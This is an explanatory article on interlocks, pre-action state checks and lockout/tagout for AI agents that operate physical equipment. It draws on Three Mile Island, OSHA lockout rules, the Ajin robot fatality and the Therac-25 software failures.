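# Interlocks and pre-action state checks for AI agents that operate physical equipment

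## What it means to check the state of equipment before acting

An interlock is a device or program that prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. Engineers have fitted interlocks to railways, switchgear and factory machines for more than a century because whoever gives a command may be wrong about the state of the equipment. AI agents can make the same mistake. These are systems built on an AI model that choose their own actions and carry them out through software tools, and some of them operate robots, chemical reactors and laboratory instruments. Before such an agent opens a valve or moves an arm, something should check that the equipment is in the condition the agent assumes, and the check is of little use if it relies on the agent's own assumption. In the well-known accident that began on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, for example,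 the operators believed that a relief valve had closed when it had not.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which contained water and steam, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank was designed to open when the pressure rose too far and close when it fell.

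That morning the pressure rose and the valve opened as designed. When the pressure dropped, the control system sent the signal to close, but the valve stayed open. No sensor measured the valve's position, and the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light showed only that the closing signal had been sent. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force reported in July 1979 that the light's signal came from a sensor on the solenoid, the electromagnet that works the valve.

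Other readings suggested that the relief valve was open, but none showed it clearly. Steam passing through an open relief valve heats the discharge pipe behind it, and operators commonly used a thermometer on that pipe to judge whether the valve was open. But as the NRC task force noted, the pipe also warms when a shut valve leaks a little, it cools slowly after a valve has opened and closed normally, and where several valves share a pipe, one open valve can raise the reading for all of them. An operator would therefore expect a hot pipe soon after a normal closure. More unusually, the pressure in the pressurizer was falling while its water level rose, because water was moving up toward the opening at the top of the tank even as the circuit as a whole ran short of water.

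The same combination had appeared in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. After about 20 minutes, operators there shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and no serious harm followed. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what the right response would have been.

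At Three Mile Island, the operators relied on the light, and coolant escaped through a stuck valve for more than two hours. An automatic system began pumping in emergency water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. They feared that the whole circuit was filling up and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on roughly 90 percent of the fuel rods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The emergency system started automatically, but nothing prevented the operators from reducing its flow because of a mistaken belief about the water level.

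Part of the problem with a light wired to the solenoid is that it is usually right, so operators have little occasion to learn that a valve signaled to close may not have closed. From incomplete records, the NRC task force counted five relief valves that failed to close properly in about 230 operations at reactors of this type, or roughly 2 percent. These reactors used the valves between about 0.4 and 4 times a year. At that failure rate, a plant that used them most often would have a stuck valve about once in 12 years. A plant that used them least often would have one about once in 115 years, so most of its operators would never see it happen.

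To fix this, the task force called for a "positive indication" in the control room, from either a reliable detector of valve position or a reliable measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. An engineering standard, IEEE-279, already required reactor protection systems to measure the relevant variable directly, as far as practical, but position lights for relief valves had generally remained indirect.

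*Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which engineers attached sound sensors to six types of relief and safety valve and operated the valves under simulated plant conditions. Depending on the type, the acoustic level with a valve open was 100 to 1,000 times the level with it shut. A difference that large is a much less ambiguous sign of flow than a warm pipe.

According to the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, the action plan that followed the accident asked all holders of operating licences, and all applicants for them, to install position indication on these valves. The NRC also added the requirement to its licensing regulations, which call for a "direct indication" that shows control-room staff whether each valve is open or shut. That wording may change, because the agency has since proposed a 553-page overhaul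 of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### State, belief, command and readback

The Three Mile Island accident illustrates the differences between state, belief, command and readback, which ordinary speech runs together. The state is the actual condition of the equipment and its surroundings, including positions, pressures, temperatures, contents and people present. At Three Mile Island, a valve was open and the reactor was losing coolant. A belief is what an operator or agent takes the state to be, based on records, earlier commands and readings. The operators believed the valve had shut. A command is the instruction sent to the equipment, in this case the signal to close the valve. A readback is a measurement of what the equipment did. A sensor on the valve stem would have supplied one, but the panel light that operators could mistake for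 a readback showed only the command.

In practice, the difference between the two depends on how far along a chain of events the sensor sits. A controller sends a signal, the solenoid responds, the valve stem moves, and the flow stops. A sensor at any point confirms the steps before it but not the ones after. The solenoid sensor could have detected a broken wire upstream. A stem sensor would have detected the stuck valve, but would miss a worn seal that leaks even when the stem is fully closed. A flow sensor would detect both. The right place to measure therefore depends on the harm to be prevented. If the harm is lost coolant, flow is the closest measurement to it.

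Readbacks can be wrong too. The US Department of Energy (DOE) warned in a 1993 standard that faults in the sensor, the signal path or the display can make valve-position lights incorrect, and that some of these faults had gone unnoticed for a significant time. DOE advised verifying a valve's position at the valve, and using remote lights only where radiation or another hazard kept people away.

### Interlocks, permissives, trips, safe states and gates

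A microwave oven door is a household example of an interlock. When the door is open, switches in the latch keep the oven from heating, whatever the cook has entered on the keypad and even if the cook doesn't know or has forgotten that the door is open.

A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start. In a car with an automatic gearbox, for example, the selector must be in park or neutral before the engine will start. Industrial equipment often has several permissives at once. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* gives the example of a large furnace, whose burners may light only after separate switches have confirmed the fuel pressure, the air flow from the fan, the position of the exhaust damper and the position of the access door. According to Rockwell Automation's *Process Permissives (PPERM)*, a manual page for a widely used family of industrial controllers,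 permissives normally have to be true to energise a piece of equipment, but the controller ignores them once the equipment is running. A permissive of this kind would not stop the furnace's burners if the damper swung shut a minute after ignition.

For that later minute a plant needs a trip: an automatic move to the safe state when a limit is crossed during operation. The breaker in a house that cuts the power when current leaks to earth is a trip. It stays off until someone resets it, and industrial trips commonly work the same way. Inst Tools, a trade site for instrument engineers, describes a pump that stops when the level in a tank gets too high. An operator can reset the trip only after the level has come down, and the reset does not restart the pump; somebody, or some control sequence, has to give that command separately. (The same site uses "interlock" for a trip that resets itself,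 a narrower sense than the one defined above.)

The safe state is the condition the equipment goes to when a check fails or cannot be completed. For a lift, it is a stationary car with the brakes clamped. Designers make the brakes clamp when the power fails, so reaching the safe state needs no working electronics. Sometimes equipment has to keep running to be safe, as at Three Mile Island, where turning down the emergency pumps was dangerous.

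A gate is software that every command must pass through and that can refuse any command. Card payments work this way. The shop's terminal cannot take the money itself, so it sends a request to the bank, whose system checks the request against the account and approves or declines it. This protects the account only if every request goes through the bank's system, because a second route would let fraudulent requests avoid the check.

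### Four ways a check can fail

A pre-action check can pass when it should fail, in some cases because it measures the wrong quantity. The solenoid light is a clear example. The pressurizer level is a subtler one, because the gauge was working and the level really was high. The operators wanted to know how much water covered the core, but they read a level that normally rises and falls with that amount. Such substitutes tend to track the real quantity in normal operation, so people come to trust them, but they tend to stop tracking it during a fault. A designer can look for this weakness in advance by asking which faults would make the action dangerous without changing the reading.

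A check can also read the right quantity too late. The computer printer that logged alarms at Three Mile Island was running more than an hour and a half behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost information. Each printed line may have been accurate for the moment it described, but anyone who took the latest line for the present condition of the plant would have been badly wrong.

For quantities that change gradually, a designer can calculate how much a reading's age matters. Suppose an action is safe only while a temperature stays below a limit L. If the latest reading is x, its age is a seconds, the sensor may be off by as much as e, and the temperature can rise by at most r degrees per second, then the true temperature could now be as high as x + e + r·a. The check should pass only if that sum is below L. For example, suppose a robot is about to pour a solvent onto a hotplate that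 must be below 60 °C. The latest reading is 50 °C, the sensor may be off by 2 °C, and the heater can add 0.5 °C per second. If the reading is 4 seconds old, the hotplate could be as hot as 54 °C, so the robot may pour. If the same reading is 20 seconds old, the hotplate could be as hot as 62 °C, so the robot may not pour.

The state can also change between the check and the action, a gap programmers call "time of check to time of use". The formula accounts for part of this gap. If the command takes d seconds to have its effect, the relevant age is a + d, so a fresh reading followed by a 20-second delay is no better than a reading that is already 20 seconds old. But the formula needs a maximum rate of change, and many hazards have no useful maximum. A person can step into a robot's path in less than a second, for example. For such hazards, the designer can keep checking during the action,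 with a trip, or hold the state so that it cannot change. Trapped-key interlocks hold the state mechanically. On an electric kiln, for instance, one key serves both the power switch and the door. The switch releases the key only when the power is off and cannot be turned back on while the key is at the door, so a person at the open kiln does not need to check the switch again.

The remaining way a check can fail is by sharing a fault with the thing it checks. A second light on the panel at Three Mile Island, wired to the same solenoid sensor, would have shown the same thing as the first, and a computer program that compared the light with the command log would have found no discrepancy. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables two supposedly separate safeguards. The defence is an independent check, whose sensor, logic and power to stop the action are all separate from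 the controller it checks. A separate sensor is not enough on its own, because people can overlook an accurate reading if nothing acts on it automatically. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and there was no way to suppress the trivial ones.

### The cost of refusing

These are reasons for more checks and wider margins, but both lead to more false blocks, which are refusals of actions that were in fact safe. The hotplate with the 20-second-old reading may well have been at 50 °C with its heater off. In that case, the refusal disrupted the experiment's timing without making anyone safer.

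Even a good check can produce far more false blocks than correct ones when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A check that catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the safe ones will stop about 10 dangerous actions and about 200 safe ones, so about 95 percent of its refusals will be mistakes. People who work with the agent will notice and are likely to bypass the check, which means deliberately disabling it for a time, and temporary bypasses often stay in place. Engineers plan for this. The Rockwell Automation instruction separates the permissives that an operator may bypass from those that nobody may, and the NRC's post-accident regulations call for automatic indication in the control room of which safety systems are bypassed.

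A false block can also cause harm. If the action is protective, such as opening a cooling valve, a gate that blocks it because a reading is unconfirmed puts the equipment in more danger. A rule of "refuse when in doubt" works only where refusal leads to the safe state.

Moving a threshold trades missed dangers against false blocks, but better measurement can reduce both. If its reading is 4 seconds old instead of 20, the hotplate check can allow more of the safe pours without allowing more of the dangerous ones. The acoustic sensor improves on the warm pipe for the same reason. This is the practical reason to spend money on sensors before stricter rules.

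### How an AI agent comes to its beliefs

The agents discussed here are built on language models, programs that take in text, and in many current versions images, and produce text. A model cannot operate equipment directly, so the software around it supplies a goal, a list of available tools and a history of events so far. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its settings, such as "close valve 3". An ordinary program then sends the command to the instrument and returns a reply in text. The surrounding software adds the reply to the history and passes the updated history back to the model, which produces the next call. This loop may run a few times or many hundreds of times.

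The model's picture of the equipment is therefore a written record, which is not updated between tool replies. Suppose the reply to "close valve 3" is "OK". In many instrument drivers, that means only that the controller accepted the message, and the valve may have stuck open. Like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, the reply confirms the command but not the valve's position. Each later step that assumes the valve is closed relies on that reply.

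A text record of equipment state can become outdated without showing it. A line that gives a pressure of 1.2 bar looks the same an hour after the measurement, unless the software timestamps the reading and something checks its age against a limit. A camera image also shows only one past moment. When a history grows long, the software may have the model summarize it, and "sent the command to close valve 3, reply OK" can easily become "valve 3 closed". The record then no longer distinguishes the command from a readback. The model also takes time to compose each call, often seconds and sometimes much longer, while the equipment keeps heating, filling or moving.

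If an agent is asked whether it is sure of the equipment's state and answers by rereading its history, its answer relies on the same information as its original belief and can be wrong in the same way. A second model given the same history has much the same problem. A tool that takes a new measurement is an improvement because it adds information the history lacked, but the agent still decides whether to call the tool, how to interpret the result and how long to wait before acting on it. A gate that takes its own reading as the command passes through removes those decisions from the agent. It also shortens the delay between check and action from the time a model needs to compose a call to the time a sensor needs to respond.

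A more capable model would help with part of this. Given the readings from Three Mile Island, it might well detect that falling pressure and a rising water level are inconsistent with a closed valve, and recommend closing the block valve long before two hours had passed. The operators had enough instruments to make that diagnosis possible. But it still depends on having the right sensors installed and the readings being current. If the only evidence about a valve is the command sent to it, the record is the same whether the valve is open or closed, so no amount of reasoning about that record can determine the valve's position.

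## Lockout/tagout: proving that the energy is gone

Maintenance workers put their hands inside machines that other people can start, and a record of who switched off what does little to protect them. In the United States, they follow a procedure called lockout/tagout, in which a worker cuts the machine off from its energy, fits a padlock so that nobody can reconnect it, and tests that the energy is gone before reaching in. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, made the procedure law in 1989 (29 CFR 1910.147). The rule covers servicing and maintenance in most factories and workshops and applies to any source of energy, including electricity, compressed air, heat and chemicals.

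### From shutdown to a locked switch

Consider a press with an electric motor, a compressed-air clamp, and a heavy ram that hangs above the work. A worker has to replace a part under the ram. OSHA's rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets out six steps in a fixed order.

The worker must first know what kinds of energy the press holds, how much of each, and how to control them. Someone who thinks of the press as only an electrical machine will cut off the electricity and leave the clamp and the ram free to move. The worker then shuts down the press with its normal controls, because cutting the power in mid-stroke can create a new hazard, such as a part jammed under the ram. Next, the worker isolates the press by opening the switch that connects the motor to the mains and closing the valve on the air line.

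Workers padlock the switch and the valve, and each lock identifies the person who fitted it. Some older devices have nowhere to attach a lock, so the rule accepts a tag, a label with a warning such as "Do Not Start". A tag does not physically hold the switch, and employers who use tags must teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security. OSHA issued the rule in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which required a lock on any device that could take one, unless the employer could show that tags gave full protection. Removing the handle of a tagged valve, for example, helps to show this.

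Isolation stops new energy from entering the machine but leaves the energy already stored inside. Air trapped between the valve and the clamp can still close the clamp, the motor's electronics can hold a charge, and the ram can fall. So the worker vents the air, discharges the electronics and props up the ram with a block. The last step before the repair is to verify that all of this has worked.

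### Trying the start control

The rule does not specify a verification method, but a common one is to try to start the machine. In OSHA's sample procedure, attached to the rule, the worker checks that nobody is exposed, presses the normal start button, and then returns the control to "off" so that the machine does not start by itself when the power comes back. According to OSHAcademy, a training provider, some companies call their whole program "Lock, Tag, Try" to emphasize this step.

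Trying to start the machine catches some common mistakes, such as opening the wrong breaker because it was mislabeled. But a machine that doesn't start may still have power. It could be waiting for a guard door to close or for a sensor signal, or its start button could be broken. The motor could then start later, once the missing condition is met. Pressing the button also doesn't detect trapped air or a raised weight. For these reasons, OSHAcademy also advises testing components for leftover charge, heat and pressure.

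### Testing the meter before and after

A voltage tester reads zero on a dead circuit, but many testers also read zero when the battery is flat, a lead is broken or the setting is wrong. Electricians therefore test a source they know to be live, then the circuit they have isolated, then the live source again.

The first check on the live source catches a tester that is already faulty. The reading on the isolated circuit catches a failure of isolation, such as the wrong breaker, an unnoticed second supply, or a generator feeding power back from the far side. The final check on the live source catches a tester that failed in between, perhaps because a lead broke. If the final check fails, the zero from the isolated circuit can't be trusted, and the electrician has to start again with another tester. The checks could still miss an intermittent fault that affects only the middle reading, and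 none of the three helps if the electrician touches the wrong terminals.

OSHA's separate electrical rules require the before-and-after check on circuits above 600 volts. NFPA 70E, a widely used US standard for electrical safety at work, applies it at lower voltages too.

Electricians may not soon notice that a tester is dead because, like the panel light at Three Mile Island, a dead tester is usually right. Suppose they test 10,000 circuits that they believe they have isolated, but 100 are in fact live and one tester in 50 is dead. If the two faults are unrelated, electricians will use a dead tester on 200 circuits. It will correctly show zero on 198 of them, but it will also show zero on the other two, which are live.

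Any sensor whose failure looks like a safe reading has the same weakness, such as a pressure transmitter that reports 0 bar when its cable comes loose. Workers can't carry a fixed transmitter to a known pressure before each use, so plants rely on periodic proof tests instead.

### Holding the verified state

A test shows that the energy is gone at that moment. The locks prevent anyone from restoring it between the test and the end of the work. But if the air valve leaks, pressure can slowly build up behind the clamp even with every padlock in place. Where stored energy could return to a dangerous level, the rule requires workers to keep checking until the job is finished or that can no longer happen.

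Before a machine returns to service, the worker checks that tools and loose items are out of it, that its parts are intact and that everyone is clear. The locks stay on during these checks so that the worker can find a forgotten spanner or a colleague behind the press while the machine still cannot start. Each person then removes the lock they fitted, and everyone who operates the machine or works near it must be told that the locks are off before anyone starts it. If a lock's owner has gone home, the employer may remove the lock, but only after confirming that the owner is not on site and making reasonable efforts to reach them. The employer must also make sure the owner knows the lock has been removed before their next shift begins.

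Sometimes a mechanic needs power briefly, for instance to turn a shaft into position. Under the rule, this is a complete release followed by a new lockout. People and tools come out, the locks come off, and the shaft turns. The mechanic then repeats the whole lockout sequence, including verification, because the machine has had power since the earlier test.

For large jobs, crews often use a lockbox. If 12 people working on a production line each locked all eight of its isolation points, they would need 96 padlocks. With a lockbox, one lock goes on each point, the keys go into the box, and each person puts a personal lock on the lid. That takes 20 locks, and nobody can reach the keys until the last person removes their lock. One employee has primary responsibility for the group and must be able to find out who is still exposed. When shifts change, the employer needs a procedure for handing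 over protection without a gap.

SAFTENG's *A robot, a conveyor, two different maintenance crews, and an amputation* describes an accident on 31 July 2016 that shows why workers need personal locks. A contractor at a car plant was replacing a robot's motor on the first floor while three technicians inspected a conveyor on the floor above. The contractor finished and restarted the conveyor from the master control panel while one of the technicians had a hand on a belt. The technician lost three fingers. A technician's own padlock on the conveyor's power supply would have prevented the restart, regardless of what the contractor believed about the floor above.

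### Why a stop button does not count

Under OSHA's rule, an energy isolating device is a mechanical device that physically blocks energy. Examples are a manual circuit breaker, a disconnect switch, a valve in a pipe, or a block under a raised load. The definition explicitly excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices.

A typical stop button signals a relay or controller to cut the current to the motor. The supply stays live on the other side of the relay, so a stuck contact, a short circuit, a programming error or a start command from another panel could restart the machine. A disconnect switch opens the power circuit itself, so a start command can't send current to the motor.

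Many interlocks on guard doors also act through the control circuit. Opening the door signals the controller to stop the machine, and closing it restores one of the conditions for starting. If a colleague closes the door while someone is inside, the interlock no longer protects that person. The rule does not forbid such interlocks, which are useful in ordinary production, but it does not let them replace isolation during work that requires lockout.

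The lockout/tagout rule exempts minor servicing during normal production, such as small tool changes and adjustments, if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production and the employer protects the worker effectively in another way. An interlocked guard might be enough. Employers sometimes interpret this exception too broadly. *Decision and Order*, from OSHRC, the independent commission that hears disputes over OSHA citations, concerns a worker who was seriously injured in 2018 while cleaning a moving conveyor belt with a hand towel. The employer argued that this was minor servicing, but Judge Peggy Ball found that the employer had violated the rule.

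The rule also exempts plug-in equipment, provided that unplugging it controls the danger and the person doing the work has exclusive control of the plug. That exclusive control serves the same purpose as a lock, so a plug left behind a bench where a colleague could put it back does not qualify.

### The robot at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. A computer showed a "Stud Fault" on Robot 23, where bolts often got stuck, according to *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reposted by Portside. The team called maintenance, but nobody came. After several minutes Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, took a tool and entered the robot's enclosure to clear the fault.

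The robot restarted and crushed Elsea against a steel dashboard frame. A co-worker hit the emergency stop, but nobody there knew how to make the robot release her. A rescue crew arrived several minutes later and locked out the robot's power switch. She died the next day. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) states that she and three co-workers had entered the enclosure to clear a sensor fault and that Ajin had failed to provide safety locks.

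The official accounts do not explain exactly what made the robot move. It had probably stopped because a sensor signal was missing, and clearing the fault restored the signal, which would have allowed the controller to continue its cycle. If so, the workers were safe only until the repair succeeded. Trying the start button might not have warned them, because a robot held by a fault can stay still with its power on. Opening and locking the power switch would have protected them either way.

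Ajin had a written lockout procedure, but its managers knew for at least two years that supervisors were not enforcing it effectively, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered robot enclosures without lockout at least five times while their supervisors were present, and the supervisors did so themselves on two other occasions. When the robot moved, several people were inside the enclosure and none had locked out the machinery.

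The company pleaded guilty to a willful violation of the lockout rule. In November 2020 a federal court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. Ajin contested OSHA's separate civil penalties until February 2023, when a judge upheld most of them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) gives the total as more than $1.3 million, while Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker’s death* (2023) gives the amount upheld as $1,072,498.

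### Injuries and citations

OSHA has long estimated that compliance with the rule prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, but this doesn't show how many people are still being hurt. The rule was OSHA's fourth most cited standard in fiscal year 2025, with 2,562 violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*. There were 2,443 violations the year before. These totals depend partly on where inspectors go, so the rise does not necessarily mean that workplaces became more dangerous.

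Safety+Health's *OSHA's Top 10* breaks down 2,177 violations from the preliminary 2025 data. Of these, 675 concerned energy control procedures, 422 training and communication, and 345 periodic inspections, together about two thirds of the total. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) analyzes 4,771 violations and attributes more than 70 percent to missing paperwork rather than missing locks.

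The paragraph on procedures requires employers to develop, document and use them, so a citation under it can mean that the document was missing or that everyone ignored it. Workers need a written procedure because it lists the energy sources of an unfamiliar machine. Without that list, a worker may lock the switch and never learn about the air line.

### The dispute over control-based methods

Manufacturers and safety engineers have argued for years that the 1989 definition is out of date. 3E's *LOTO 4.0* points out that factories now have laser scanners that detect a person and stop a machine within a fraction of a second. They also have safety-rated controllers, which typically use duplicate circuits and test themselves for faults. These controllers are much less likely to fail unnoticed than an ordinary push button, but the rule excludes both from the list of isolating devices.

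The main practical argument for a change is the time that lockout takes. If a full lockout and restart takes five minutes, locking out for each of the five entries that workers made at Ajin in a quarter of an hour would have added 25 minutes of stopped machinery. Nothing excuses the company for tolerating those entries, but people under production pressure will be tempted to skip a procedure that takes far longer than the task. A quicker method with a slightly higher failure rate could protect more people if they used it.

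A sensor protects only against the situations its designers anticipated. The same Bloomberg Businessweek investigation describes a 2013 accident at Matsu Alabama, another parts maker. Reco Allen was leaning inside a metal press to load it when the operator, who had not noticed him, started a cycle. The press had a light curtain, a set of beams meant to keep it from running when someone was too close, but Allen was slight enough that the beams missed him. The press severed his right hand. Three years earlier, a worker had reported a near miss on an identical machine, and the plant's general manager later recommended extra beams, which would have cost $6,000 to $7,000. A senior executive chose a $150 safety bar instead. A power switch locked in the off position protects a worker wherever he is in the machine, and he can check it without knowing how anyone designed or configured the controller.

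In *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), OSHA asked the public under what conditions control-circuit devices could be safe and what changes robots had brought. In July 2026 the government announced in its regulatory agenda that OSHA planned to publish a proposed rule by November, and Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reported that it would probably cover computer-based controls. According to the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, technical advances may have made control-circuit devices safer. A proposal would not change employers' duties, because the 1989 definition stays in force until OSHA adopts a final rule.

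Standards bodies have moved faster than OSHA. The American Society of Safety Professionals told 3E that its voluntary standard on hazardous energy, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, had steadily expanded beyond mechanical lockout. The standard now allows alternative methods for some tasks when a risk assessment supports them. An employer can follow it and still break OSHA's rule, which takes precedence.

Control-based methods seem easiest to justify for short, frequent tasks, and for designs that, like a padlock, let the worker prevent a restart. For example, a worker could remove a personal key from a safety-rated controller before entering a robot's enclosure, and the controller could block a restart until the key was returned. This would be quick, and the worker would keep control over the restart, which they would not have if a scanner determined when the enclosure was empty.

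### When software can send the start command

Many machines now accept start commands over a network, from a scheduling program or an AI agent, as well as from a panel. An agent that manages a production line could easily repeat the contractor's mistake with the conveyor. It might have a message that the motor replacement is complete, no record of the inspection upstairs, and a goal of getting the line running. Even if it reasoned soundly from that information, its start command could injure someone. A padlock on the power supply keeps the conveyor from starting, whether the command comes from an agent or from a person at the panel.

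Software often has a "maintenance mode" that blocks commands while a flag is set. This can prevent accidents, but under OSHA's definition it is part of the control circuit. If the agent can clear the flag, it can remove the block itself, as if it held the key to a lock. A note in the agent's instructions that a press is under repair is weaker still because, like a tag, it works only if the agent heeds it.

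Remote commands also complicate the "try" step. Pressing the local start button tests only one way to start the machine, and the network may provide several others. This hardly matters if the power switch is locked open. If protection depends on the controller, someone has to test each way and watch the machine itself, not the software's reply.

During a lockout, an agent can still carry out the orderly shutdown, list every isolation point for the machine, and watch a pressure reading for hours in case energy builds up again. The worker who will reach into the machine should fit the lock, verify that the energy is gone, and keep the key. The agent should also treat a fault reset as a start command. Software engineers often have a program clear an error and retry, but on a line like Ajin's, that could restart a robot while the people who fixed the fault are still inside.

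## Therac-25: a safety check inside the program it was meant to guard

A padlock suits a repair that takes an hour, but a machine that treats patients all day needs a check before every use. In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, the same computer program controlled the set-up and checked it. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of these machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, machines of this model gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, pieced together from court papers, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

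### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow, intense beam. To treat shallow tissue, it spread the beam to a safe concentration with magnets and used the electrons directly. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped flattener that made the dose even. The flattener absorbed most of the radiation that entered it, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, which could kill a patient if the beam missed the flattener.

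A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, called field light, a mirror in the path let the operator aim with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. Three microswitches signaled the turntable's position to the computer.

AECL and a French company, CGR, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. Both models kept the original hardware protection. The Therac-20, which also had two modes, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The program moved the turntable, read the switches and determined whether the beam could come on.

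### The editing fault at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a patient an electron treatment of 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, which displayed "verified" and "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the same thing happened.

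Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The machine displayed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers, the sensors that measured the dose.

The clinic's manual did not explain Malfunction 54. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work. Stoppages were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators could press P up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Operators had learned from these harmless stops to override the warning, even though it was real at Tyler.

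AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and the clinic put it back into service. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly.

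The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared memory. According to Leveson and Turner, the fault developed as follows:

1. The keyboard task stored the chosen mode and energy in a two-byte variable.
2. One task read the low byte and moved the turntable to match.
3. Another task, Datent, read the high byte, looked up the beam settings and began setting the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
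4. The magnet routine was supposed to watch for edits during those 8 seconds, but it looked only while a certain flag was on. A delay subroutine turned the flag off after the first magnet.
5. A later edit therefore changed the screen and the stored variable, but Datent did not look up the beam settings again.
6. Datent then checked whether data entry was complete. The variable it consulted recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, so the program moved on.

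At Tyler, the turntable moved to the electron position, matching the corrected entry, while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program took both the turntable position and the beam settings from the same two-byte variable, but it read the two bytes at different times. It apparently had no check that compared the results.

### Blown fuses in the Therac-20

AECL had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, and the older machine had the same editing fault. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class of students started, then ran for months without trouble. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing and found that certain sequences coincided with the blown fuses.

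The Therac-20's protective circuits monitored the beam-spreading equipment directly, so inconsistent settings in the program did not affect their measurements, and the circuits kept the beam from turning on. The same fault that killed two patients at Tyler therefore only blew some fuses at the school.

The fuses had been blowing since the school acquired the machine, but nobody had traced the problem to the software until the accidents. An interlock that works well can hide a fault in the controller. Engineers may then reuse the controller in a machine that lacks the interlock, believing that years of safe operation have proved the program sound. To prevent this, someone should record each refusal and look for its cause, even if nobody was hurt.

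### The skipped check at Yakima

On 17 January 1987 a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", but the field-light mirror was still in the beam's path. The operator turned on the beam and, when the machine paused, pressed P to proceed. The patient, who may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, died in April from complications related to the overdose.

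Unlike at Tyler, the program did have a check for this hazard. While the machine was being prepared, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, and a separate task compared the turntable's position with the one the treatment needed. The two communicated through a one-byte variable called Class3. A nonzero value meant that the position needed checking, and zero meant that everything was consistent. The pseudocode below combines the two tasks in one loop:

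```
1  repeat
2      Class3 = Class3 + 1        (one byte, so 255 + 1 gives 0)
3      fault = no
4      if Class3 is not 0 then
5          if the turntable is in the wrong position then fault = yes
6  until the operator has given "set" and fault = no
7  allow the beam
```

Leveson and Turner do not specify what cleared an earlier fault or exactly how the "set" command ended the waiting, so lines 3 and 6 are a simple reconstruction that fits their account.

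Suppose the turntable is still in the field-light position. On pass 255, line 2 raises Class3 to 255. Because Class3 is not zero at line 4, line 5 runs, detects the wrong position and sets `fault` to "yes". Line 6 then sends the program back to line 1, and the beam stays off.

On pass 256, line 2 adds 1 to Class3, which holds 255. A byte cannot hold 256, so Class3 returns to 0. Line 3 sets `fault` to "no", as on every pass. Because Class3 is zero, line 4 skips line 5, and the program does not compare the turntable's position with the treatment. If the operator has given the "set" command, both conditions in line 6 are met and line 7 allows the beam. At Yakima, the operator gave the command just as Class3 returned to zero.

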